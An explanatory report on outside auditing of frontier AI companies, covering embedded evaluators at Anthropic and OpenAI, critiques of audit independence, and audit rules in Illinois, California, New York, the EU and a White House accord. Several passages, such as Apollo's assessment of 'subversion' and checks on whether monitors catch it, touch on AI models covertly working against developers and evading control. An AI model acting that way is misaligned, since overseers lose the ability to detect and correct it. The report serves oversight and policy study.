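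For its pilot assessment of four developers earlier in the year, METR had stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. By the autumn METR had seen more and had to withhold more, so readers had to rely more on its judgement. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and outside experts who might have interpreted it differently could not see it.

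### Assessors embedded in the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

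#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to study this information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing the most capable models and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

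Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators can publish their findings. Anthropic can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic had over the October review.

#### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for them.

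Apollo's assignment shows how closely the two kinds of audit can fit together. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI's safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

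Apollo can get evidence on the second and fourth claims by testing the models, but for the first and third it also needs records of training and internal use. If those records were incomplete, good test results would not make up for what was missing.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run but has not yet agreed to study others, so it could miss a problem in a smaller run.

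OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and makes auditors look for better evidence. But it also gives OpenAI influence over the information that records are least likely to contain.

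#### What the critics say

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor in that position may improve a model without giving the public much assurance about it.

Other critics doubt that embedding can work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those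 supervisors, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees was a "recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo described how auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays come to regard them as friends. But he also insisted that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Because auditors have to spend time with employees to understand a company, the practical answer is to limit how long each auditor stays. Audit teams could rotate their members, and a second team that had never worked in the building could check the conclusions.

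Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised, clearly verifiable claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Under those conditions, an assessor's report is an expert opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. METR's redacted assessment illustrates her concern. Her objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a company ran a test before release or told the public what its private report said.

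### Is auditing a ritual?

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors were increasingly checking an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, which is different from doing the work well. An audit could then reassure people while giving them little information, and when it failed, they often called for more audits.

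TÜV's visits to PIP fit Power's description. The certifier examined the system meant to control the gel and never the gel itself, and the scandal led to more auditing. But the new rules call for surprise visits and product tests, which address the weakness Power described.

You can tell a real audit from a ritual by asking whether the result would have been different if the company had been doing badly. TÜV's visits fail this test, because PIP kept its certificate while committing fraud. METR's reviews do better, since they found inadequate evidence in one report and an understatement in another, which embarrassed the company that had let METR in. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low when it reviewed the February and August sections on automated research, so nobody has yet seen what happens if METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous.

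Manheim and colleagues are more worried about safety-washing, in which a company uses safety work mainly to improve its image. They think internal audits easily turn into this, and that industry-led audits lack credibility. They also think a fixed standard would not solve the problem, because AI products change too quickly. In their example, ChatGPT switched underlying models and gained the ability to handle images within about a year. They propose a permanent standards board with the independence to keep updating its requirements, as in accounting and aviation.

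The auditor's dependence on the company it audits is the hardest of these problems to solve. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. But Anthropic supplied the data, the interviews and free use of its models to analyse them, and decided what METR could publish. Anthropic also writes some of the criteria, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety framework since the previous report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but an auditor should also report the result under the old one.

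### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An audit can be thorough and honest and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), the largest study of this question so far, collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or at an identifiable developer.

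Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action on only one.

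These figures support the sceptics, though less strongly than they seem to. A company may repair a fault without announcing it, especially if describing it would help attackers, or may replace the model before the report appears. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of significant findings that companies ignored. Outsiders cannot tell how far below 86% the true share lies, because they cannot distinguish a silent repair from no repair.

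Companies sometimes respond to criticism. After METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. But correcting a report doesn't show whether Anthropic would have changed a model or delayed a release.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on industries such as food, transport and finance. An auditor with access to a developer's records could begin with the 154 findings. For each finding at that company, the auditor would look for records of when the report arrived, who received it, what they decided and any change to the model or its safeguards. A tester would then repeat the original test on the current version. If the fault is gone and the records show a repair, the company deserves credit that it has not publicly received. If the fault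 is still there and nobody opened the report, the company needs to fix both the model and the way it handles findings.

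## Which kind of audit laws and agreements require

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. An audit required by law doesn't depend on an invitation, but laws differ widely in what they require the auditor to examine. Four questions help classify them. Does the law apply to the developer, the model or the application? Who sets the criteria? Does the auditor check only compliance with those criteria, or also whether they are adequate? What must the auditor see, and what must the developer publish?

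### Illinois's yearly compliance audit

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

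The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits only of "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. The Act therefore does not cover biased hiring tools.

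#### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must publish a safety framework, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from models used inside the company. The developer must comply with its framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

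The developer sets the thresholds and safeguards for the topics the state chose, so it writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The audit is therefore mainly a compliance review, and a developer can pass it by making only weak commitments.

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements about risk. Later sections contain the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for employees who raise concerns. The auditor would check the developer's process for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe one, but would not have to read exit agreements like OpenAI's.

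The Illinois Act requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028. They must hire an auditor from the same day, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later. An auditor who began that January could assess the design of the controls but would have no records of how they had operated under the Illinois rules, though most large developers will already have had frameworks under California's law for two years. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

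#### Access and the auditor's report

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the Act. The audit clause doesn't mention interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may make the auditor read material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits are understandable for model weights, but an auditor without notes or copies would struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion.

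The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, name the people involved, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The description of methods lets readers see whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

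The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints the senior staff responsible for them and what authority it gives them. This part of the audit could show that a manager is responsible for a risk but cannot change the product.

#### Could the auditor avoid testing a model?

An auditor could probably meet the Act's requirements without testing a model. The Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance, and its audit clause never mentions testing, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the Act as requiring audits of AI models. An auditor could deliver everything the Act lists by reading the framework, sampling the records of evaluations and release decisions, and assessing the controls.

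Other provisions give a careful auditor reasons to test anyway. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's published results are true. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer reports a score of 12%. The auditor may be able to confirm from the logs that staff recorded 12%. But if staff gave the model too little time, it might score 30% on a proper test, and the auditor would have to rerun the test to find out. Even if it did score 30%, the developer might not have broken the rule on misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

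The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. If auditors come to regard rerunning a sample of tests as best practice, the Act would in effect require it. Until then, two auditors could do very different amounts of technical work and both comply.

#### Conflicts, publication and penalties

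A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make payment depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people on the audit. But the Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. No clause expressly bars a firm from auditing controls it helped to design. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat.

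Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. If the two offices ask to see the report, they again receive a redacted version under the Act. Officials might therefore know little more than the public about the evidence behind a favourable conclusion.

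The attorney general can seek a fine for each violation, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The labour for Apollo's work at OpenAI cost an estimated $800,000, so the first fine for skipping an audit could be about as much as the cost of a thorough audit.

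An auditor who reports that a developer broke its framework gives the attorney general evidence for a fine, so the developer has a reason to promise less next year. The developer must publish a justification for any material change to its framework, so outsiders can at least notice if it weakens its promises.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely resemble the Illinois law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But neither state has an equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins'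 *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, to report on new models, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer could truthfully report that none were involved. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but state officials must learn of the breach from an incident report, an employee or the company's own publications, so they may not find out about a skipped test if nobody reports it.

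Developers that operate in all three states will need an audit for Illinois anyway, and officials in California and New York can read the published version. Congress could change this. The Illinois Act also lets a company instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as suitable. To be designated, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

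### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, but providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 17, will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

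The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the Act, while others have to show this in some other way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

This chapter asks for both kinds of audit evidence. For evidence about the organisation, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks, and for providing assurance that its processes are adequate. It must give the responsible people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. At least once a year, it must also review whether its safety framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The signatory can carry out both parts of this review itself.

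To check the technology, the signatory must evaluate the model itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. It can omit the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but it weakens the incentive to search hard. A signatory that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

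Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU gives officials much more power than Illinois does to examine models directly, but the public gets no yearly audit report.

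### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December commitments list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control to which they agreed:

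- Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

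The accord follows the three lines model closely. The external auditor examines the company's controls, so this is a governance audit, even though the controls are supposed to monitor models. Whether the audit also involves technical work depends on what "working" means. An auditor could check that a monitor was switched on and that staff read its alerts, or could run a technical test by sending the monitor known examples of dangerous behaviour and counting how many it caught.

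The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force in December, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has undertaken | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
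| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for these controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors will at first have no agreed criteria. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. Stan also notes that the audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could keep every promise in the table without any audit being finished.

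The "key areas" that the controls must monitor also have no full definition yet, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026). If one company includes models used only by its own researchers and another does not, their auditors' conclusions will cover different things.

### Who is qualified to be the auditor?

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

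Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, published methods and independent quality checks. She discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance, and it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. But she identifies real gaps. For instance, it is unclear whether the METR team already working at Anthropic would count as the company's external auditor.

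She also argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and controls, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything. The American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC combine both kinds of assessment in one product, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

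The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that, compared with an internal review, an outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of perspectives, methods and expertise. These two benefits can also serve as criteria for judging a scheme. The Illinois Act addresses both through its rules on payment and competence. The accord calls for independence but lets each company decide what that means.

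The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, adds that good rules about auditors would not solve the technical problems. It is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, or to foresee how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. If the available tests are poor, an audit can be weak even when the law requires an independent auditor with full access.

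State legislators have proposed several bills to settle who may audit AI. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and that certified developers get some legal protection if sued over harm. These bodies would conduct adequacy reviews, judging whether a developer's precautions were good enough. But if several bodies competed for customers, developers could choose the most lenient. Virginia's HB 797, from the 2026 session, takes up a similar idea and calls the bodies independent verification organisations.

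California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed that people who audit AI under state law register with a state agency and follow conflict-of-interest rules, and that there be a public channel for reporting their misconduct. Although a register would not require any developer to have an audit, it would help a state like Illinois, whose Act requires auditors to be competent but does not specify who checks that they are.

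### Should rules attach to the developer or the model?

Most of these regimes had to decide which companies to cover before deciding what to audit. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued that rules for the most capable AI should apply to large developers as organisations. Coverage could depend on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development instead of the computing power used to train a particular model.

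They argue that training compute is an unreliable sign of risk. Developers can now make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which adds no training compute. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They also argue that many risks come from what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects its secrets or uses unreleased systems in its own research. A rule aimed at large companies would also spare small ones the cost of compliance.

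The July 2026 incident at OpenAI supports the second part. The model mainly responsible was a research model with reduced safeguards, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model might not have covered it. The second part also fits Brundage and colleagues' advice to treat the company as the main unit of analysis.

Supporters of model thresholds have good replies. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter because developers can measure it, estimate it before training starts, and generally get more capable models by using more of it. They did not want compute alone to determine which precautions a model needs. A test based on company size also has gaps, because it can miss a small group that adapts a powerful open model. As training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build dangerous models without spending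 much. The test may also make a large company fill in forms about models that pose no serious risk.

Illinois uses both tests, so it requires an audit only if a developer has a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. This exempts small companies and large ones without such a model, but it has the gaps of both tests. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train an extremely capable model and escape the audit for lack of revenue. If a covered developer trains a separate, smaller model below the compute limit, that model may fall outside its framework even if it is just as dangerous. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue for the laboratory, because training such models requires heavy spending before a company earns anything.

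What triggers an audit and what the auditor should examine are separate questions. A law could identify companies by the compute used to train their models and require an audit of their governance, as Illinois does. It could also identify them by their spending and require outsiders to test every model. The strongest argument for covering the whole company is about scope and does not justify leaving out the technical tests.

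### The regimes compared

The table includes New York City's Local Law 144 because the law requires a test of a tool's outcomes but no examination of the employer. The Illinois Act, by contrast, requires an examination of the developer but no test of a model.

| Regime | Unit | Who sets the criteria | Type of review | What the auditor sees | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | State and developer | Mainly compliance | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report |
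| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer and its models | State and developer | No required audit | Nothing by right | Framework and reports on new models |
| SB 813 (2025 form) and HB 797 | Models and applications | Private bodies with state approval | Adequacy | Depends on the body | Depends on the body |
| AB 1405 (2025 form) | Auditor | State | No new audit | Depends on other laws | Register of auditors |
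| EU Code of Practice | Developer and model | Code and developer | Both, partly by the developer itself | The model, for outside evaluators | Summaries where needed |
| EU high-risk rules | Provider and AI system | EU law and standards | Compliance | Documents, data and sometimes the model, under Annex VII | Database entry for many systems |
| White House accord | Developer | Mostly the developer | Whether controls work | Undefined | No report required by the four layers |
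| Local Law 144 | Application | City | Outcome test with no pass mark | Records of the tool's decisions, or test data | Summary of results |
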